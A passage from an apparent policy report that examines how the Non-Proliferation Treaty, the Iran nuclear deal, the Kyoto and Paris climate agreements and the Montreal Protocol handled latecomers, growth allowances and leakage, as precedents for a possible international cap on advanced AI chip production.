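The bargain was also better for some countries than for others. Most of the 124 states then in the United Nations had little prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up almost nothing and gained some assurance about stronger neighbours. Countries that could build one had much more to lose. India's negotiator said in 1967 that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in its economic development. India stayed out, and Brazil and Argentina did not join until the 1990s. Under a chip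 freeze, a country with no plans for a chip plant would resemble the first group, while Japan, which has a half-finished one, would be closer to India.

### Is disarmament a condition of the other duties?

During the negotiations, India and Sweden proposed a package in which non-weapon states would accept their duties only alongside specific measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that this would make a treaty impossible. Sweden gave way and India rejected the treaty. Mexico's ambassador, who introduced the wording that became Article VI, called the article an "imperfect obligation".

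The treaty's text does not make the promise not to acquire weapons conditional on Article VI. *Evaluating the NPT*, published on former American official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, calls disarmament an ancillary issue and non-proliferation the principal one. BASIC, a British think tank, argues that the treaty's duties interlock and that governments damage the treaty's authority by treating them as separable.

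The International Court of Justice gave some support to the second view in a 1996 advisory opinion, which said that Article VI requires states to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as to hold them. But the duty has proved hard to enforce. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested many of its nuclear bombs, sued Britain under the article, and in 2016 the Court dismissed the case on the ground that no legal dispute had existed before the suit. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided it.

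The link may be political instead. During the negotiations, a British minister warned that without some progress on disarmament the treaty "will not last". It has lasted, but it has not been tested without any such progress, because arsenals fell by more than four-fifths after 1986, mostly because the Cold War ended. Scheinman (2021) describes continuing disagreement over whether new arms control agreements affect other countries' decisions about weapons. No country has left the treaty over slow disarmament. But in 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

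Developing countries can demand a hearing under the Montreal Protocol when promised money falls short, but a state disappointed by Article IV or Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot do even that.

### Did the treaty slow the spread of weapons?

The simplest evidence that the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons is that few countries have them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. But most members probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so their restraint proves little about the treaty's effect.

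CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who counted 13 earlier statistical studies of the question. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Their own unit of analysis was the country-year, or one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1980. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, then paired members with non-members that looked about equally likely to join and compared how often each group pursued weapons. The estimated chance of pursuit in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, about five-sixths lower.

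The method works only if the researchers can measure what made countries join. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so two countries that match on the measured factors may still differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Very few countries have built the bomb, so reclassifying a handful of cases can also change the results. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. It is reasonable to conclude that the treaty held some countries back, but the exact figure deserves little trust.

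#### Peaceful aid and weapons programmes

The civilian nuclear help promised in Article IV may have undermined the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats.

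Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied a source of help that earlier studies had left out, the IAEA's own Technical Cooperation programme. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium mining to spent fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. This warning applies only to fuel-cycle aid, and much of the IAEA's aid goes to other things, such as cancer treatment and crop research.

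In both studies, the cause could run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Other scholars doubt that the danger is general. Hymans (2011) argued, mainly from the case of Tito's Yugoslavia, that civil cooperation can often hamper weapons work in developing countries. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes that rarity to governments that feared weapons would spread and intervened to stop it, which made their prediction partly self-defeating. If so, civilian aid was safer because suppliers kept watching what recipients did with it.

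### How Japan, India and South Korea gained room

The treaty gives every non-weapon state the same rights, but a country that wants to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel usually depends on foreign suppliers. The United States attaches conditions to the fuel and equipment it sells, and buyers often need US consent before reprocessing fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) traces a revival of American proposals to limit enrichment and reprocessing plants. Under the strictest form, called the "gold standard", the buyer gives up both technologies. The United Arab Emirates accepted it in 2009, on condition that no other non-weapon state in the Middle East would get better terms from the United States.

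#### Japan

Japan had almost finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai when President Carter turned against reprocessing in 1977. After hard negotiations, Washington let the plant start under temporary limits. An agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance consent for 30 years, replacing case-by-case permission. It renewed automatically in 2018, and either side can now end it with six months' notice.

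The consent has benefited Japan more by giving it the option to reprocess than by supporting an actual reprocessing industry. A much larger plant at Rokkasho, in the north of the country, was due to open in 1997. In 2024 its owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. Japan meanwhile owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, most of it stored in Britain and France, where Japanese utilities had sent fuel for reprocessing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so Japan's stock would be enough for more than 5,000.

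#### India

India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate rules on nuclear sales. From 1992 its members would not sell reactors or fuel to a non-weapon state unless the IAEA inspected all of that state's nuclear activities, a condition India refused.

In September 2008 the Group exempted India from that condition. India had agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection by 2014, to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and not to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. The other eight reactors remained uninspected, and India kept its weapons.

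American officials argued that some inspection was better than none, and that India had been careful about its own exports. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, and that a country outside the NPT was getting what members had renounced weapons to obtain. Both arguments were sound, but the decision probably owed more to India's size and the American wish for a partner against China. Pakistan asked the United States for a similar deal and did not get one. The exemption did not change Article IX(3), so India gained trade but not the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state. India is still not a member of the Group, largely because China has opposed its entry.

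#### South Korea

South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s while secretly exploring weapons. It dropped the purchase in 1976 under American pressure. In 1992 it renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a joint declaration with North Korea, which later did both. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allowed some research on spent fuel and set up a joint commission to consider enrichment below 20 per cent, but gave no general consent to enrichment or reprocessing.

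South Korean politicians have long asked why Japan is allowed to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel when their own country, which runs more than two dozen reactors and buys all its enriched uranium abroad, is not. In November 2025, after a meeting between President Trump and President Lee Jae-myung, the two governments announced that the United States supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The details still have to comply with American law and the two countries' 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement.

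Japan and South Korea are both rich American allies and members of the NPT, but in 1977 Japan had a nearly finished reprocessing plant, while South Korea had just cancelled its purchase of one. Japan in effect got credit for what it had already built. The plant alone does not explain the result, because South Korea's weapons research also made it harder to trust. Still, a latecomer that gives up its factory early may find it difficult to ask for one later, and Japan's negotiators would have reason to remember that if anyone asked them to pause the chipmaker Rapidus.

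### Iran's limits with expiry dates

Iran enriched uranium as a member of the NPT, but it had hidden some of its work from inspectors, and the Security Council ordered it to stop enriching. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept tighter limits than other non-weapon states in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits were to end after set periods, counted from January 2016.

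| | Before the limits | Limit | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 19,000 installed | 5,060 | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | nearly 20% until 2013–14 | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | – | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | – | 25 years | January 2041 |

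The 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. About two-thirds of its weight is uranium, so at 3.67 per cent enrichment a full stock would contain around 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. American officials estimated that the limits together lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

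Critics focused on the dates when the limits would end, which would arrive whether or not Iran had become more trustworthy. Iran could wait, keep its engineers employed and then legally build a far larger enrichment industry. After about eight years, it could resume testing some advanced centrifuges in larger numbers. President Obama said in April 2015 that the time Iran would need to get a bomb might shrink almost to zero around years 13 to 15, though a State Department spokeswoman later said his words had been mixed up.

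Defenders of the agreement answered that Iran would not have signed permanent limits, and that ten to fifteen years of restraint were worth having. Iran's promise never to seek a nuclear weapon and its ordinary duties under the NPT had no end date. The agreement's stated aim was that Iran would eventually be treated like any other non-weapon state. Permanent special limits would have put it in a third class, below non-weapon states such as Japan.

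The negotiators might have met both concerns by tying each relaxation to a formal IAEA finding that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. They used this condition for one stage, the lifting of some remaining sanctions, but let that stage begin after eight years even without the finding. Iran had reason to prefer fixed dates to a stricter condition, because other governments could delay any step that depended on a judgement about its conduct.

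Nobody found out how the dates would have worked, because President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its limits. About a year later Iran began to exceed them. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. In September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the United Nations sanctions that the agreement had lifted, about four months before the limit on centrifuges was due to end. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

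So the agreement is weak evidence for or against fixed dates. It is better evidence of the latecomer's risk of losing what it was promised if the government changes in another country before those dates arrive.

### The failed conference of 2026

The war became an issue at the review conference in New York that spring. After four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, say an important reason was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft stating that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected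 nuclear sites.

Every non-weapon state has already made the promise in paragraph 15. Iran was asked to accept a text that singled it out, shortly after two nuclear-armed countries had bombed it.

It was the third conference in a row to fail. The United States blocked the final text in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops occupied. Regional conflicts were the immediate cause each time, so the three failures do not reflect only dissatisfaction with disarmament.

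Still, the disarmament dispute was serious in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February with nothing to replace it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the draft lost the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Many non-weapon states had understood the 1995 extension that way. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) predicts that many of them will conclude that the five now care about the treaty only for stopping others from getting the bomb.

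The draft would have given non-weapon states a small gain: a structured discussion of the weapon states' progress reports at the next conference. The United States proposed saving the section on reviews by adopting it as a separate decision. Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package, and the proposal failed too.

NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, sees some truth both in the view that the treaty is in grave decline and in the view that its legal commitments matter more than the lack of an agreed document. Those commitments all remain in force, and the parties did agree to hold the next review conference in 2031.

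## What happened when climate treaties gave some countries room to grow?

Governments have used three methods to let some countries emit more greenhouse gas while others cut. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the emissions of rich and former communist countries but not those of developing countries. It also allowed several of the capped countries to emit more than they had in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target.

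Most greenhouse gas emissions are by-products of making electricity, steel, cement and other goods. A limit on emissions therefore also limits production, unless a country finds a cleaner way to make the same things.

### Capped and uncapped countries

The division into capped and uncapped countries dates from the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its Annex I lists the countries that then belonged to the OECD, plus Russia, Ukraine and other states leaving communism. Every other party counts as developing. In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate new limits for Annex I countries alone, and they set those limits at Kyoto in 1997. The limits covered emissions from 2008 to 2012 and were meant to bring the group's emissions at least 5 per cent below their 1990 level.

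The Kyoto Protocol gave developing countries more freedom than the Montreal Protocol had, because its exemption for them had no end date or ceiling.

In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference opened, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting specific, scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period. The senators also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. A limit that let China's emissions rise would have met the condition on developing countries, but a grace period would not have, because China would have had no limit while the United States was cutting its emissions.

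President Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. According to *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), the United States argued that ratification would put it at an unfair competitive disadvantage. Nobody knows whether the Senate would have accepted a treaty that capped China, since the Senate's second condition gave opponents another reason to refuse.

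In 1997 China emitted about three-fifths as much carbon dioxide as the United States. It passed the United States around 2006 and now emits more than twice as much. When governments wrote the lists, China's emissions per person were a small fraction of the American figure, so the exemption was easy to defend. Part of the later growth served foreign customers. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011) estimates that China's net exports accounted for 27 per cent of its emissions in 2007.

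The lists also matched countries' wealth poorly from early on. Aichele and Felbermayr point out that Romania had a binding limit while South Korea and Israel, which were much richer, had none. A country could be moved to the capped list only with its written consent, and the large developing economies had no reason to give it.

As the Kyoto Protocol's first set of limits neared its end, Japan, Russia and Canada declined to take new ones. The world's two largest emitters were still uncapped, the United States because it had refused to ratify and China because it was classed as a developing country. The UNFCCC's *Targets for the first commitment period* records that Canada left the Protocol in December 2012. The next round of limits, for 2013 to 2020, covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions.

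### Rich countries with permission to grow

Annex B of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997) caps each listed country's emissions at a percentage of their level in a base year, usually 1990. The cap was 92 per cent for the European Community, 93 for the United States and 94 for Japan. Three countries had caps above their base-year emissions, with Norway at 101 per cent, Australia at 108 and Iceland at 110.

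Norway, Iceland and Australia were not poor. Norway and Iceland could argue that cuts would be unusually hard because they already got nearly all their electricity from renewables and had no coal power stations to replace. Australia's population was growing and its economy relied heavily on coal and mining, and its negotiators held out for their terms until the end of the conference. These precedents would help Japan argue for Rapidus.

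Australia's real allowance was larger than 8 per cent. Article 3(7), printed in the Parliament of Australia's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2008), required countries to add emissions from land-use change to their base year if land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990. Australians were clearing a lot of woodland that year. Clearing then fell sharply, which left room for emissions from power stations and vehicles to rise by far more than 8 per cent.

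Iceland's second concession, agreed in 2001, is the closest climate precedent for a single new factory. One aluminium smelter can greatly increase the emissions of a country that small. The parties therefore agreed that a very small emitter could leave a large new plant's process emissions out of its total, provided the plant ran on renewable energy and used the best available practice. The exclusion could not exceed 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly half of Iceland's emissions in 1990, and Iceland could not sell any unused part of it. A percentage increase alone would not have worked for Iceland because its baseline was too small for the increase to cover a smelter, and a chipmaker with a tiny baseline has the same problem.

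In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) compared final emissions with limits for the 36 countries that took part fully. Nine had exceeded their limits, including Norway and Iceland despite their higher targets. All nine still complied by using the Protocol's other provisions, mainly by buying permits or credits from abroad.

### How the EU shared one target

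The Protocol allowed countries to pool their targets, and the fifteen countries then in the EU did so. They had to cut their combined emissions to 8 per cent below the base-year level, and in June 1998 their ministers divided that cut among themselves. The UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* (2002) attributes the differences in their shares to expected economic growth, the mix of fuels and the structure of industry.

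The table shows the division in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The base-year figures follow from the percentages and from the limits in tonnes in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 December 2006* (2006).

| | Limit (% of base year) | Base-year emissions | Change allowed or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 79 | 1,232 | –259 |
| United Kingdom | 87.5 | 776 | –97 |
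| Italy, Netherlands, Belgium, Austria, Denmark, Luxembourg | 72 to 94 | 1,037 | –86 |
| France, Finland | 100 | 635 | 0 |
| Sweden | 104 | 72 | +3 |
| Ireland | 113 | 56 | +7 |
| Spain | 115 | 290 | +43 |
| Greece | 125 | 107 | +27 |
| Portugal | 127 | 60 | +16 |
| EU total | 92 | 4,266 | –345 |

Portugal's allowed increase of 27 per cent came to only 16 million tonnes a year because Portugal was a small emitter. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland together could add about 94 million tonnes a year, and the British cut alone was enough to offset this. The fifteen national limits added up to within 0.1 per cent of the EU's limit.

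Germany and Britain could leave other countries room to grow because their own emissions were already falling. Much of East German industry had closed after reunification in 1990, and British power companies were replacing coal with gas for their own reasons. By 2002 German emissions were already 18.9 per cent below the base year, against a required cut of 21 per cent. Under a chip cap, there would be no similar decline to make room for latecomers, because TSMC is expanding.

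#### Did the poorer members keep within their limits?

For several years it looked as if they would not. European Environment Agency figures show that in 2002 all four emitted more than they would be allowed to from 2008.

| | Change from base year by 2002 | Limit for 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | +41.0% | +27% |
| Spain | +39.4% | +15% |
| Ireland | +28.9% | +13% |
| Greece | +26.5% | +25% |

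Greece finished within its limit. Ireland and Portugal closed their remaining gaps by counting the carbon that growing forests had absorbed, according to the European Environment Agency's *Progress towards 2008–2012 Kyoto targets in Europe* (2014). Spain exceeded its limit and had to buy many permits and credits.

The EU as a whole did better than it had promised. Its fifteen members' emissions averaged 11.8 per cent below the base year, before counting forests or purchases. But the agency attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the reductions it observed across the EU to the recession. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland were among the countries hit hardest by the crisis after 2008, so their record does not show that they could have kept within the limits during ordinary growth.

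Italy, which had to cut its emissions, was the last to comply. In 2014 it was still about 18 million tonnes short of its target and had to plan to buy more credits. Countries with growth allowances were therefore no more likely to have trouble meeting their targets than countries with ordinary ones.

#### Losing the allowance after catching up

EU governments later took the allowance away from countries that had become rich, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol have never managed to do with South Korea. For 2020 they set new national limits, measured against 2005, for emissions outside the EU's carbon market. Ireland, by then one of the richest members, had to cut these emissions by 20 per cent, Spain by 10 per cent and Greece by 4 per cent, while Portugal could increase them by 1 per cent. The largest increases went to newer and poorer members, such as Bulgaria (20 per cent) and Romania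 (19 per cent). The carbon market has its own reserve of permits for new plants.

The limits for 2030 ended these allowances. The regulation, as EU Monitor reproduces it, required cuts of 30 per cent from Ireland and 2 per cent from Romania, and allowed no country an increase. The EU tightened the limits again in 2023. All the old limits had expired together and governments had negotiated a complete new set, so no country had to go through a separate and humiliating procedure to "graduate".

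The EU had advantages that a global treaty would lack. Its poorer members received large regional subsidies from the common budget, and the Commission could sue governments that broke EU law. Other groups of countries could use the same arithmetic, but few would trust one another enough to rely on it.

### Surplus permits for Russia and Ukraine

Kyoto limits were set as permits that governments could trade. Each permit let a country emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a country below its limit could sell spare permits to one above it (Point Carbon, 2012). Officials calculated the number of permits by multiplying a country's base-year emissions by its percentage in Annex B, then by five because the limits covered five years.

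Russia and Ukraine could each emit 100 per cent of their 1990 level, which was far more than they emitted after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia's base-year emissions were 3.32 billion tonnes, so it received permits for 16.62 billion over five years. The UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) gives its emissions for that period as 11.19 billion tonnes. The surplus of 5.43 billion was more than the fifteen EU countries emitted in a year. Ukraine's emissions had fallen by more than half, so its surplus was even larger in proportion.

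Critics called these permits "hot air", because selling them would let a buyer emit more without anyone making an effort to emit less. The case for them was partly practical, because the Protocol could take effect only once countries accounting for 55 per cent of the capped group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach that figure without Russia, which ratified in 2004.

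Shishlov and colleagues estimated that the capped countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limits, and that hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of that. They calculated that the group would still have complied without the hot air. It would also have complied if the United States and Canada had taken part, which would have used up about 1 billion tonnes of the margin. With both changes together, it would have missed its target by roughly 0.8 billion tonnes a year.

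The surplus did less damage than critics had feared. With the United States outside the Protocol, there were few buyers, and several governments avoided buying surplus permits for fear of embarrassment. The Protocol let countries carry unused permits forward, but Russia couldn't do so because it took no limit for the next period.

China's large baseline for refrigerant gases under the Kigali Amendment has the same weakness, although it comes from high recent output rather than from a collapse. In both cases, negotiators fixed a formula without checking what limit it would produce. A surplus matters more when a country can sell it, because someone else can then use it. Iceland's exemption for new plants was safer in this respect because any part Iceland did not need lapsed.

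### Did emissions move to uncapped countries?

Economists call the climate version of trade leakage "carbon leakage". They usually express it as a rate. If the capped countries cut 100 tonnes and the others emit 20 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 20 per cent. Most of the computer models that Aichele and Felbermayr review predicted rates between 5 and 40 per cent for Kyoto. One predicted 130 per cent, which would mean that the treaty increased world emissions.

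Aichele and Felbermayr studied actual trade across 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. For each flow of goods between two countries, they calculated the carbon dioxide released in making the goods, including emissions from suppliers further up the chain. A car's total, for example, includes emissions from the coal burned to generate electricity for the steelworks.

They then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their economic size and the cost of trading. They added each country's Kyoto status, counting a country as committed from the year it ratified a binding limit. Countries that ratified may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the model also adjusted separately for each country in each year and for each pair of countries.

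They estimated that a country's commitment raised the carbon dioxide emitted in making its imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 per cent, and the emissions per unit of those imports by about 3 per cent. The evidence of leakage was strong in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals, paper and mineral products such as cement. There was no sign of it in textiles or wood.

The 8 per cent measures the change in a trade flow, not the share of the cuts that moved abroad, so it is not a leakage rate. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, a companion study using similar data, comes closer to measuring leakage. It compares average emissions in 1997 to 2000 with those in 2004 to 2007. To separate the effect of Kyoto from the motives for joining it, the study uses membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for joining Kyoto, on the assumption that countries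 which like multilateral treaties tend to join both and that the court itself has no effect on emissions.

Estimated this way, Kyoto commitments lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent and raised the ratio of its net carbon imports to its domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. Its carbon footprint, the emissions caused by everything its residents consume or invest in, did not measurably change. The study concludes that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

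That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The data end in 2007, a year before the limits began, so both studies measure how countries behaved while preparing for them. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most capped countries ratified, and its exports then boomed. The trade study's adjustments may not fully separate that boom from Kyoto's effect. A 2019 study of the EU's carbon market by Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that it had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad, though permits were cheap during the period studied and many factories got them free.

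Based on these studies, some leakage is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Leakage also depends on what the uncapped countries can produce. Dozens of countries can make steel or cement, but very few can make advanced AI chips, so leakage from a chip cap would be slow at first. Countries already building chip plants would be the most likely to cause it.

To counter leakage, the EU has since January 2026 applied a charge to the carbon emitted in making imported steel, aluminium, cement and a few other goods. The charge removes much of the advantage of producing in a country without an emissions cap. It also undoes part of what developing countries thought the climate treaties had promised them, and they have complained about it at every recent climate conference.

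### When each country chooses its own target

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments gave up trying to assign emissions limits. Each party writes a "nationally determined contribution" and renews it every five years, and each contribution should be stronger than the last. The Agreement requires parties to report their progress and take measures towards their targets, but not to reach them. Developed countries are still supposed to take the lead, although the Agreement does not list which countries count as developed.

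Many more countries took part. Only 36 participated fully in Kyoto's first round of limits, while 167 parties had submitted new contributions under Paris by 18 November 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from this year's climate conference. One of them, China, promised in 2015 that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and in September 2025 that it would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. No government could have imposed such a target on China under Kyoto's lists. But China has not said how high the peak will be, so higher emissions before then raise the level from which its cut is measured.

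Other governments gave themselves growth allowances without calling them that. Climate College's *Facts4COP21* compared countries' first contributions with forecasts of what each would have emitted anyway. It found that Russia's target for 2030 was 533 million tonnes above the forecast and Turkey's was 506 million tonnes above, so neither target required any effort. Turkey had promised to emit up to 21 per cent less than its government's own forecast, which assumed very steep growth in emissions. Russia again measured its target from 1990.

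Nobody is responsible for making sure that countries' contributions add up to the Paris Agreement's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. If every country did what it has promised, the world would warm by about 2.6 °C. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) compares this with well over 4 °C without cooperation under the United Nations. Simon Stiell heads the UN's climate secretariat, so he has an interest in showing that this cooperation worked. Much of the improvement came from cheaper solar and wind power, which the Agreement encouraged but did not bring about alone.

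A cap meant to keep total output below a dangerous threshold could fail if each country chose its own limit. Ten governments could all comply with the limits they chose for AI chips, and the total could still be far too high.

The Paris Agreement also addressed the Senate's old complaint about developing countries, but the United States still withdrew in November 2020. It rejoined in February 2021 after a change of president and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. Letting a country set its own target can persuade it to join a treaty, but won't keep it in once its government no longer wants any target.

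The International Court of Justice tried to limit governments' freedom to set their own contributions in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It said that each country's contribution must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that together the contributions should be capable of achieving the temperature goal. It also said that countries outside the climate treaties have duties under general international law, which now matters for the United States. But the opinion is not binding, and the judges did not calculate any country's share.

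### Money, fossil fuels and the failed pact of 2026

Countries no longer have assigned limits to argue over, so their dispute about differentiated treatment is now largely about money. At Baku in November 2024, governments agreed that developed countries would take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. They also called on everyone to work towards $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources. Developing countries had wanted far more than $300 billion, and India's delegate objected angrily as soon as the chairman declared the goal adopted. China and other wealthier developing countries may contribute but don't have to, so the 1992 division between developed and developing countries still determines who must pay.

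Developing countries estimate that they need $455 billion to $584 billion a year until 2030, according to the draft decision from this year's conference. Governments asking for help have no reason to keep their estimates low.

That conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, and ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. The overall political statement drafted by its presidency, the "Antalya pact", failed after the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The pact contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries also criticised the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

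Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance and on the EU's carbon charge. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and much of their account of the closed meetings comes from unnamed sources. But their account matches Carbon Brief's on who rejected the text.

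In the last talks, Panama and Fiji were on the same side as the EU, Britain and Switzerland, while large fossil fuel producers and fast-growing economies opposed them. The two sides did not match the old lists of developed and developing countries. Poor countries that expect to suffer most from warming want limits on everyone's emissions, including those of other developing countries. That conflict had been hard to see because all of them had been grouped together as "developing countries" since 1992.

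Governments disagreed less over the wording on differentiated treatment than over what they wanted to attach to it. The draft repeated the Paris formula of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in the light of different national circumstances", and said that developed countries should take the lead. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) nevertheless lists equity among the widening rifts, alongside finance and fossil fuels.

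Governments adopted decisions on adaptation, technology and help for workers who lose their jobs in the move to clean energy. They could not agree on guidance about what a national contribution should contain, so that item passes automatically to next year's conference in Ethiopia. Until they agree, each government can keep choosing the baseline for its own contribution.

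## How have limits made room for new plants, new firms and small suppliers?

Iceland's exemption for aluminium smelters was meant for new factories in a rich country. The Montreal Protocol had a broader rule of this kind from the start. Article 2(6) gave industrial countries a construction credit, which let them count the output of unfinished chemical plants as if they had been running in 1986. Other limits have made room for newcomers by moving quotas between producers, holding back a reserve for new firms, or letting small quotas grow faster than large ones.

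### Credit for unfinished CFC plants

According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), a country could add a plant's output to its 1986 production baseline only if it met all of these conditions:

- The country did not have the ten-year delay for developing countries.
- The plant was under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, the day the conference adopted the treaty.
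- National legislation had provided for the plant before 1 January 1987.
- The builders finished it by 31 December 1990.
- The extra production did not raise the country's consumption of the controlled chemicals above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.
- The government notified the treaty's secretariat no later than the time it added the output.

The condition about legislation did most to prevent abuse. Governments had been negotiating the treaty for months before September 1987, and a company can sign a contract in a week, so companies had time to sign one in response. But the cut-off for legislation fell less than a month after the first December 1986 talks on the text, so a government had almost no time to pass a law.

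The condition also suited the Soviet Union unusually well. Soviet five-year plans had the force of law, and the plan then in effect ran from 1986 to the end of 1990, which was also the clause's deadline for finishing a plant. A private company in the United States or Japan would rarely have had its factory written into national legislation. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* described the rule at the time only as permission for the Soviet Union to complete CFC plants it was already building.

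Soviet negotiators had first asked for terms much more generous to countries with low consumption. Under UNEP's *USSR Proposal for Article II* (1986), governments would have agreed a limit on world production and then set each industrial country's consumption limit partly by its population. On the figures the two governments later reported to UNEP, the United States used about three times as much of these chemicals per person as the Soviet Union, so a limit based on population would have favoured Soviet industry. The final treaty used each country's own 1986 level instead. The construction credit gave the Soviet Union a small part of what its own proposal would have given it, and at the closing session its delegate was still asking for more flexibility for low-consumption countries.

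The ceiling of 0.5 kilograms per person mattered because other governments knew little about Soviet industry. McDonald's (1989) report for the US Department of Energy, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, had to rely on estimates of Soviet production from 1975. The Soviet Union had about 280 million people, so it could use the credit only up to a total consumption of around 140,000 tonnes, however many plants turned out to be under construction.

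#### Did the Soviet Union use it?

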